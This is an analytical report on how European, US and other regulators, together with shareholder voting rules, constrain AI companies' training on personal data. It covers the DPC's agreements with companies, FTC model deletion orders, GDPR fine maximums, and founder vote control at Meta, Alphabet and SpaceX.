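On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reported in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages reached through agents or similar tools, but had committed not to after talks with the DPC. The DPC says that such training seriously intrudes on the privacy of users and non-users and "is not compliant with the GDPR".

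These commitments probably protect third parties better than anything else a European authority has obtained from AI companies. A ban on training, unlike an opt-out, protects people who write to the agent's user whatever settings the user has chosen. The companies also dropped their plans before training began, so nobody has to remove the messages from a finished model.

However, the commitments cover only email and direct messages. A photograph of a friend in hospital would be covered if the friend had sent it privately, but perhaps not if the agent found it in the user's photo library. The DPC also told companies that they may train on health data and other sensitive data only if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have committed not to train on such data at all, but talks continue. None of this prevents an agent from reading a message to carry out a task, and Sunderland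 objects only to some later uses of what agents collect.

The DPC's statement names no company and quotes none of the commitments, so outsiders cannot check its account or find out whether a particular agent's provider has made a commitment. A voluntary commitment does not bind a company as a formal order would, although the DPC says it will act if companies break their commitments. No court has tested the DPC's view of the law. To challenge it, a company would first have to refuse the DPC's request and wait for an order.

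### Meta's pause and return

Meta announced in May 2024 that it would train its AI on public posts from adults' Facebook and Instagram accounts in Europe. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and let people object through a form. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) found that users struggled to understand the notices and that some could not open or complete the form, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). The privacy group noyb had complained to authorities in eleven countries. Meta paused the plan in June at the DPC's request.

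During the pause, which lasted almost a year, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the board published in December 2024. Meta returned to the DPC in February 2025 with new risk assessments, clearer notices, a longer notice period, a better objection form and additional measures to filter the data and remove identifying details. The DPC decided that it had no grounds for further action at that time, and Meta began training on 27 May 2025.

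The DPC's request delayed Meta's training in Europe by nearly a year and made refusing easier. Cross-Border Data Forum says the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original plan, which is true of the safeguards. But Meta kept its central choice to train on public posts by default, relying on legitimate interest and leaving it to users to object, so people who never saw or understood the notice were in much the same position as before.

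A consumer advocacy centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop the restart. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found, on a preliminary examination, that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would work equally well, and that the balance of interests favoured Meta because of the safeguards and the right to object. It noted that its view matched the DPC's assessment.

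The Cologne court was also lenient about sensitive data. It accepted that some posts would contain such data about third parties, but drew on case law about search engines to conclude that the ban on processing it would apply only once the person concerned asked for removal. This is hard to reconcile with the EU Court of Justice's view that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban. Relying on removal requests also gives people little protection in practice, because someone may never know that their sister has posted about their illness.

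A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then sought an injunction from the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig. The court rejected the request in August 2025 because SOMI had waited too long to claim urgency, and did not decide whether the training was lawful. Neither ruling is therefore a full judgment in Meta's favour, but together they allowed the training to continue. Informal supervision can also influence the courts. The DPC never approved Meta's plan, but its decision not to act helped Meta in Cologne.

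### The DPC's figures

In September 2026 the DPC published figures on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is separate from its inquiries and mostly voluntary. A company describes a planned product, and the DPC asks questions and makes non-binding recommendations. It never certifies that the product complies with the GDPR. The figures below come from William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026).

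| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| AI products and services discussed, 2021 to 2025 | About 180, of which 143 involved generative AI |
| AI's share of the DPC's talks with large technology companies | About 1 in 35 in 2021; about 1 in 4 in 2025 |
| Launches that received recommendations, 2024 and 2025 | 59% |
| Recommendations per product | Median of 3; at most 18 |
| Recommendations that concerned transparency | 72% |
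| Launches delayed or cancelled after the DPC intervened | 9: one in 2022, one in 2023, four in 2024 and three in 2025 |

The case studies are more informative than the totals. One unnamed platform wanted to train on every public post, comment and article since it was founded, arguing that training was part of its original purpose of improving its services. The DPC recommended leaving out everything from before 2014, because people could not have expected this use when they wrote it. The platform complied, and the recommendation is the only likely reason, since the platform had argued for using the whole archive.

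In January 2025 the DPC tested a chatbot that was already in use and found that people without a subscription could not opt out of training when using a mobile phone. Reading the company's privacy policy could not have revealed this fault, which may have affected about 7.7 million people in Europe. The company fixed it by February and promised not to train on data it had collected while the opt-out was missing.

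The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws favourable conclusions from this record, but the DPC is judging its own method. The DPC says its supervision has secured "significant improvements" in areas such as transparency and children's data, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. The number of recommendations measures the DPC's activity rather than how much the products improved, since a request to reword a notice counts the same as a request to leave out years of old posts.

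The DPC also reports that it did not delay the launch of 95% of products. This could mean that companies fixed problems in time or that the DPC seldom insisted on anything expensive. The DPC wants at least eight weeks to examine a product, but many companies contact it much closer to the launch, which makes the second explanation more plausible in those cases. An outside reviewer could determine which explanation is right by comparing the original plans with the launched products, but would need access to documents that companies share with the DPC in confidence.

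### Quiet supervision or fines?

The table below compares the main European interventions.

| Intervention | Time until the practice changed | What the public could see | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | Immediate; new safeguards within a month | The order and its conditions | A privacy policy, an opt-out and an age check |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI, 2024 | No change | A reasoned decision | Nothing |
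| DPC's request to Meta, 2024 | Weeks | The pause and the new safeguards in outline | Almost a year's delay; clearer notices and easier objections |
| DPC's court action against X, 2024 | Days | The court case and X's objections | Deletion of some datasets |
| DPC's inquiry into X, 2025 | No decision after about 20 months | Its subject | Nothing so far |
| DPC's request to X over Grok Bot, 2026 | Weeks | A commissioner's interview | A suspension on unpublished terms |

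Requests, bans and urgent court action have been much faster than fines. Speed matters more for AI than for most other uses of data because data is hard to remove from a trained model. A fine that arrives nineteen months later may punish a company for a model it has already replaced.

Fines can also go uncollected or be annulled. The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, but the Irish state has received only about €20 million, or about 0.5%, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*. Companies are still challenging many of the decisions, so the state may collect more. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR.

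Italy has also fined Luka, the maker of the AI companion Replika, €5 million, according to Slaughter and May. The Garante had already suspended access to Replika in 2023, so the faster measure again came before the fine.

One clear advantage of formal decisions is openness. They explain how the authority interprets the law, so other companies can follow them and courts can correct them. Users, competitors and researchers mostly cannot read the terms that companies and the DPC agree on in quiet supervision. But in Italy, the Garante removed even its formal OpenAI decision from its website after the court suspended it.

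Other authorities can also correct a formal decision. In a case about Facebook's advertising, the DPC had accepted Meta's legal basis and proposed a fine of at most €36 million. Other authorities objected, the EDPB overruled the DPC, and the final fine, in January 2023, was €210 million. The DPC consults its counterparts during voluntary supervision, but they have no vote on an informal recommendation, so it is much harder for them to correct one that is too lenient.

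Quiet supervision nevertheless depends on formal powers. X stopped using the posts in 2024 only after the DPC went to court, and a company may agree to a later request partly because of that case. If inquiries last for years and courts keep annulling fines, companies will have less reason to cooperate. X's record suggests that the effect of one intervention fades. About two years after making its commitment on public posts permanent, X started training on a new kind of European data and again stopped only when the DPC intervened.

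### Orders in other countries

Brazil's data-protection authority at first went further than the DPC. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to immediately stop training on Brazilians' posts and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of delay. Meta suspended some AI features in the country and proposed a compliance plan. The authority lifted the ban on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, leave out data from minors' accounts for the time being, and simplify its objection forms, including those for people without an account.

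Much as in Europe, training continued, but with better notice and a simpler way to refuse. Brazil reached this outcome in two months instead of nearly a year. The daily fine was far too small to matter to Meta, so the company more likely complied because it did not want to defy an order in one of its largest markets.

South Korea's data-protection authority used access to the country's market in a similar way. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there at the authority's request. The authority found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a Chinese company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, revised its privacy policy and returned to Korean app stores in April.

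Italy reached no such compromise with DeepSeek. The Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, which led to the app's removal from Italian app stores, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *Dal deepfake ai dati degli studenti*. This protected people who would otherwise have downloaded the app. But a ban changes a product only if the company wants to return to the market enough to accept the regulator's conditions, and there is no sign that this one changed how DeepSeek trains its models.

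LinkedIn suspended AI training on British members' data in September 2024, after the UK Information Commissioner's Office raised concerns. It resumed in November 2025 with notices and an opt-out. The office is now turning its attention to AI agents. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says the office will act against companies that rush to market without meaningful controls, but does not plan to publish its guidance until spring 2027. The DPC had already obtained X's suspension in the same month as that warning.

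### Model deletion orders in the United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the FTC has used a harsher remedy than any of these authorities have. Its model deletion orders require a company to delete both the unlawfully obtained data and the models built with them, because a company that kept the models would still profit from breaking the law.

The case of Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, shows how such an order works. The company told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. Everalbum also used some of their photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

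Everalbum settled the case in 2021. The order required it to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without proper consent, and any model it had developed wholly or partly with users' biometric data. It had 90 days to destroy the models and then had to confirm this to the FTC under oath. The FTC could not have fined the company for a first offence of this kind, so losing the models was the most serious part of the settlement.

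The FTC has used the remedy mainly against companies with small, specialised models:

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | It deceived Facebook users about the data its app collected | Algorithms derived from the data |
| Everalbum | 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and deletion | Face-recognition models |
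| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Its app collected children's data without parents' consent | Models built with the data |
| Ring, Amazon's home-camera company | 2023 | Staff and contractors could watch customers' private videos | Models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Its face-recognition system wrongly marked shoppers as likely thieves | Models built with the images |
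| Avast, a security-software company | 2024 | It sold users' browsing data after promising to protect their privacy | Models its subsidiary had derived from the data |

Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself and the other companies settled, so no company has fought a model deletion order in court to a final judgment. A judge might limit such an order if it covered a much more valuable model.

The FTC was more restrained in its 2023 case over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. It alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings for years, even when parents had asked it to delete them, and had used such recordings to improve Alexa. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and delete certain recordings. It also had to stop creating or improving products with data that people had asked it to delete. But the order did not require it to destroy the existing Alexa models. Of these cases, this one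 most resembles a dispute over chatbot conversations.

As of December 2026, no US authority appears to have ordered a company to destroy a frontier model. One legal reason is that developers built most of their early models from public web pages, whose authors they had promised nothing, so there is little basis for a deception case. Training on user conversations is easier to challenge if a company has broken its own terms, but most companies' terms now openly allow it.

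The remedy is also very blunt when applied to a large model. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and 0.1% of its training text came from conversations the company had promised not to use. That share of the training cost would be $1 million, but an order covering models built "in whole or in part" with the data would destroy the entire model. The company would lose the $1 billion and the model's sales, and other businesses would lose the products they had built on it. A regulator or judge could easily find this disproportionate.

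A narrower order might be possible. Developers often train first on general text and use conversations only in later stages. If a company had saved the model before adding the unlawful conversations, it could return to that version and repeat only the later training. This would cost much less than starting again, but the company would need a record of which data it used at each stage. An order would also be of little use for a model whose weights the company had already released, because the company could not recall other people's copies.

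In a comparable copyright case, Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books in 2025 for $1.5 billion. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy its trained models.

Federal policy has also made a deletion order less likely. In July 2025 the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. That December the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The Rytr order did not require the company to delete a model, but the reversal suggests that the FTC would hesitate to order the deletion of a leading American model.

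The FTC's current investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI could still test this, since it covers their privacy policies. The case for deletion would be strongest if a company had trained on the conversations of users who had refused. The FTC warned in 2024 that a company may also act unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changes its terms to allow new uses of data it already holds. A company that announced the change and asked each user to choose, as Anthropic did in 2025, would be much harder to challenge, even if most users left training switched on.

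European authorities could also order the deletion of a model as a last resort, but none appears to have done so to a large language model. The DPC had X delete datasets in 2024 and has since concentrated on keeping private messages out of training. This is cheaper for the company than deletion and protects people more reliably, but it works only if the authority learns of the plan before training begins.

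## How do the pressures differ between AI labs and listed platforms?

Investors have more influence over a frontier lab that needs their money than over a listed platform whose advertising pays for its AI. Regulators can do more to the platforms, which hold far more old personal data, face larger maximum fines and in some cases already operate under a regulator's order. SpaceX faces both kinds of pressure because it owns a social network and a lab that loses billions of dollars a year.

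| | OpenAI and Anthropic | SpaceX, with X and xAI | Meta and Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | A nonprofit at OpenAI; founders and a trust at Anthropic | Elon Musk | Founders, through shares with ten votes each |
| Money for AI | Investors and customers | Investors and Starlink | Mainly advertising profits |
| Data already held | Conversations, mostly since late 2022 | Posts since 2006; chats with Grok | Two decades or more of posts, contacts, searches or email |
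| Disclosure | OpenAI publishes no full accounts; Anthropic reports results and risks since listing | Results and risks since listing | Results, risks and shareholder votes for more than ten years |
| Record with regulators | Recent investigations and lawsuits | Irish inquiries; two halts to training on Europeans' data | Large fines and long-running FTC orders |

### Ten votes per share

The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with ten votes each, while the public's voting shares carry one. A founder who owns a fraction f of a company's shares, all with ten votes, has 10f / (10f + 1 − f) of the votes if everyone else holds one-vote shares. This reaches one half when f is 1/11, so about 9.1% of the shares is enough for control. Zuckerberg's 61% of Meta's votes corresponds to about 13.5% of its shares. Alphabet also has a third class of shares with no votes, which it can issue without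 weakening its founders' control.

Outside shareholders can therefore agree almost unanimously and still lose. In 2026, shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on proposals to give every share one vote. Support was 26.5% at Meta and 31.2% at Alphabet, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. Without Zuckerberg's votes, support at Meta was 85.2%, according to corpgov. At Alphabet, the founders had 52.9% of the votes. If they opposed the proposal, at least 66% of the other votes were in favour.

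Mark Zuckerberg's votes also keep Meta's directors in office. John Elkann, an Italian industrialist who missed more than a quarter of the company's board and committee meetings in 2025, won re-election with 82.7% of the vote. Without Zuckerberg's votes, he would have had 44.6%. Even a shareholder proposal that won a majority would usually be only advisory.

### Shareholder proposals on AI and data

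A proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, is the clearest measure of what investors think about AI training data. It asks companies to assess the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data" in their AI. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* records the terms of the 2025 version, which would have required Meta to publish the assessment within a year and update it annually, but allowed it to omit proprietary information. The 2026 version made the same request.

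| Meeting | Proposal | In favour | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI data sourcing | About 36% | No controlling founder |
| Meta, 2025 | Report on AI data usage | 9.9% | At least 25% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on AI data usage | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on AI data usage | 12.4% | At least 25% |
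| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI data usage | 12.3% | At least 26% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | At least 7% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | 20.1% | No controlling founder |
| Amazon, 2026 | Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | 18.4% | No controlling founder |

The 2026 estimates for Meta come from corpgov. The others are minimums because they assume that the founders voted against and that every shareholder voted. Assuming full turnout can greatly understate outside support. It would put outside support for Meta's 2026 data proposal at only about a quarter, but many small shareholders did not vote, so Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes that counted.

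Founder control explains why these proposals get much less support at Meta and Alphabet than elsewhere. The climate proposal won 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, but only 6.9% at Meta and 7.4% at Alphabet. Without the founders' votes, the Meta and Alphabet results become 22.3% and at least 15%, close to Amazon's. The proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes, because none won a majority of outside votes. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

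Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. At least part of the 2026 fall came from unpopular new proposals rather than waning interest. One of these, for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon, received almost no votes, while support for the data proposal hardly changed from 2025.

No visible change in data practice followed any of these votes. Meta's board called the report unnecessary, and shareholders filed the same request again a year later. The votes may understate investors' influence, because companies sometimes make private concessions to get shareholders to withdraw a proposal. Shareholders withdrew three proposals at Amazon in 2025, but Glass Lewis does not say whether they got anything in return.

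Recent SEC policy has made it harder for shareholder proposals to reach a vote. A company that wanted to leave a proposal off its ballot used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop reviewing most of these requests for the coming season. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven and none reached the ballot, whereas two or three would have at the 2025 rate. Some of the seven may have had nothing to do with AI. Meta did not try to exclude any proposals in 2026. Shareholders can still sue over an exclusion, but a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC.

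### Advertising profits and outside capital

Advertising brought in $50.08 billion of Meta's $51.24 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, Meta made a net profit of $26.77 billion, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*. That is more than the $20 billion OpenAI was trying to raise over the autumn.

OpenAI must persuade investors to fund its next models, whereas Meta can fund its own from advertising even if its shareholders object. This independence can help or harm safety, because Mark Zuckerberg could afford to hold back a dangerous model for a year, but investors also could not stop him from releasing one.

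A falling share price can still influence a founder. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital urged Meta in an open letter to cut its staff costs by at least 20% and spend much less on virtual reality. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day that week, and two weeks later the company dismissed 11,000 people, or 13% of its staff. Its revenue was also falling, which alone could explain the dismissals. Meta kept spending heavily on virtual reality, Zuckerberg's favourite project.

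Customers also have less influence over a platform than over an AI lab. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Meta has millions of advertisers. More than 1,000 of them boycotted Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, and Meta's revenue still rose by 22% that quarter.

The platforms' independence from investors is limited. Axios reported in June 2026 that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. But if investors wanted too much in return, Google could slow its building programme and rely on its large profits, whereas OpenAI would run short of cash.

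### How large can a privacy fine be?

The maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher amount when turnover is above €500 million, so it sets the maximum for the companies compared here.

| Company | Revenue | 4% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $201 billion in 2025 | About $8 billion |
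| Anthropic | About $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 | About $1.4 billion |
| OpenAI | About $35 billion expected in 2026 | About $1.4 billion |
| SpaceX | $18.7 billion in 2025 | About $750 million |

The law bases the maximum fine on revenue from the financial year before the fine, so the maximum can rise sharply from one year to the next for a fast-growing lab. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.5 billion, so a fine this month could not exceed about $180 million. From January, authorities would use its 2026 revenue, which would be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matched the third. The maximum would then be about $2 billion. Meta's maximum would also rise, to about $10 billion if its full-year 2026 revenue grew by 26%, as it did in the third quarter.

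Authorities have never fined the largest companies anywhere near these maximums. The *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, counted 2,685 fines with complete details up to March 2026. They totalled €6.11 billion, less than the maximum for a single fine on Meta. The largest was the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's DPC imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It was a little over a quarter of the maximum at the time.

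A smaller fine can still hurt a lab more than a larger one hurts a listed platform. Meta could pay even the maximum fine out of its profits, but a loss-making lab has to use its investors' money and may have to explain the fine when it next asks them for funding.

Meta's biggest legal costs have come from outside GDPR enforcement. In October 2025, it warned investors that trials over young people's use of its services might cause a material loss (Meta, 2025). It then recorded legal charges of $2.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026) and $9.89 billion in the third (Quartr, *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2025 summary*, 2025). Together, these charges exceed the total of all GDPR fines in the CMS count.

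### What group turnover means for X

The GDPR uses competition law's definition of a company, which covers a whole economic unit and not just one legal entity. SpaceX bought xAI, which already owned X, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The maximum fine for X's current conduct therefore depends on revenue from rockets and satellite internet as well as from the social network. If X stood alone with revenue of $3 billion, its maximum fine would be $120 million, about a sixth of SpaceX's.

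The limit on fines may be lower for X's earlier conduct. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has based the limit on the acquired company's own turnover alone when the infringement came before the takeover. If courts apply the same rule to the GDPR, the lower limit would cover X's training on public posts in 2024, and the higher limit would cover its training in October 2026 on data its AI agent had gathered.

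Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing, about $15 billion in a full year, will also add about $600 million to the maximum fine. The money SpaceX raised by selling shares does not count, because it is not turnover.

### SpaceX as a platform and a lab

SpaceX resembles a platform in the data it holds. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI and warns that fewer or less useful posts on X could slow Grok's development. askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a copy of a press article, reports that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features. Most of the people whose posts could help train Grok therefore do not use it.

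In the same filing, SpaceX said that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode give users more flexibility but also make explicit or exploitative content more likely. The company disclosed investigations in several countries into whether people had used its AI to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. It named the DPC's February 2026 inquiry and an FTC inquiry into chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. It also warned that European privacy law could restrict how it trains Grok.

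SpaceX added that it had already lost access to some markets because of regulators' actions. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether future bans could affect SpaceX as a whole or only xAI. A case in Brazil has shown that penalties can reach the rest of the group. In August 2024 the country's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets there because X had allegedly broken Brazilian law, although SpaceX did not yet own X. X had been defying the court but began to comply within weeks. The freeze was probably not the only reason, because the court had also blocked X throughout Brazil. But now that SpaceX owns X, a regulator that cannot get much from X may be able to put pressure on a much more profitable business.

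SpaceX's finances look more like a lab's. Its AI business made an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025, more than the $4.4 billion operating profit of the division that includes Starlink. Semafor's lower figure of $1.2 billion is an adjusted loss that leaves out large costs, such as the declining value of equipment. SpaceX also spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other long-term assets for AI, about three-fifths of its total capital spending.

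The stock-market listing did not end this need for money. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the proceeds to repaying debt and buying radio spectrum, leaving less than $18 billion for AI. The AI business spent $7.7 billion on long-term assets in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, $18 billion would last about seven months.

SpaceX gives investors less say than Meta does, even though it needs so much outside money. Musk had about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must own at least 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, and keep them for six months. Under the SEC's ordinary rule, $2,000 of shares held for three years is enough.

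SpaceX's bylaws also require the shareholder to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk together holds only 17.6%, so nobody can meet this condition without asking him. Meta's shareholders can show that a third of outside votes favour more disclosure about AI data, but SpaceX's shareholders will probably never be able to hold such a vote.

SpaceX shareholders will also find it harder to sue. The 3% threshold also applies to derivative suits, and at the offer price it is much higher than the earlier estimate of $37 billion. Other shareholder disputes go first to a Texas business court, and to arbitration only if another court refuses to transfer a case there. SpaceX's bylaws forbid class actions, in which many investors share the cost of one case, in every forum, so someone who lost $500 because of a false statement about Grok would have no good reason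 to sue alone. Courts have not settled whether all these terms are enforceable.

### The FTC's order against Meta

The main American restraint on Meta's data practices predates the chatbot boom. In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order and would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The GDPR caps fines at less than half that share of turnover. A stricter order took effect in April 2020 and runs for twenty years.

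Under this order, Meta must maintain a privacy programme, assess the risks of new or changed products before introducing them, and let an independent assessor check its work. An independent board committee oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company complies. EPIC, a privacy group, stresses that Meta must run an effective programme, not merely try its best. The order also benefited Meta by settling earlier claims that the FTC knew about.

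Meta's AI products must go through these reviews, but the order does not prohibit training on users' posts. In October 2025, after Meta said it would use people's conversations with its AI to select advertisements, the Center for Digital Democracy (2025) asked the FTC to use the order to examine Meta's AI data practices. Meta began using the conversations this way in December. The FTC has not announced any action under the order over this practice or AI training. The internal reviews may have led Meta to drop or change some plans, but outsiders cannot see them. The public evidence shows that the order has made Meta document its decisions about AI data, but not that it has forced Meta to change them.

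The FTC tried to go further in May 2023, when it alleged that Meta had repeatedly broken the order and proposed to forbid it from profiting from the data of anyone under 18. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the agency had never proposed this for any company. Yuan and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy* that the ban would cover targeted advertising and AI training.

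In its *Commission Order to Show Cause*, the FTC relied on its power to change an order when the facts, the law or the public interest require it. Meta replied that the agency had no authority to change a settlement this way. The commissioners rejected that argument in the *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024), but Meta kept fighting in court. In April 2026, after a setback for the government in an appeals court, the two sides were still disputing whether the FTC could proceed. The ban was not in force nearly three years after the FTC proposed it.

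The FTC's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could also end in a long-lasting order. An order that only required privacy reviews would probably change little about training. One that specified which conversations a lab may train on would be easier to enforce, and the FTC would do better to include that rule at the start than to try to add it later.

### Which differences are narrowing?

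Listing has made the labs more like the platforms in what they disclose and who controls them. Anthropic must now publish its results and main risks, and OpenAI will have to if it lists in 2027. Anthropic's founders can defeat a proposal from outside shareholders much as Zuckerberg can at Meta, although Meta has no equivalent of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. Someone who bought $2,000 of Anthropic's stock at its listing cannot submit a proposal under the SEC's ordinary rule until November 2029.

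Advertising is narrowing the difference in data between AI labs and listed platforms. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI now has the same reason as Meta to learn what they want to buy. It will probably face more of the complaints about profiling and children's data that regulators have brought against platforms for years. Its growing revenue also raises the maximum fine it could face. But OpenAI has only a few years of conversations, while Meta and Google have much longer records, including information about people who have never used a chatbot.

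The need for capital remains the largest difference. OpenAI's advertising revenue of $3 billion a year would cover less than four weeks of its 2026 cash burn. Until advertising or subscriptions cover much more of its costs, OpenAI will have to satisfy investors in a way that Meta does not, and will also face more of the regulation that comes with Meta's business.
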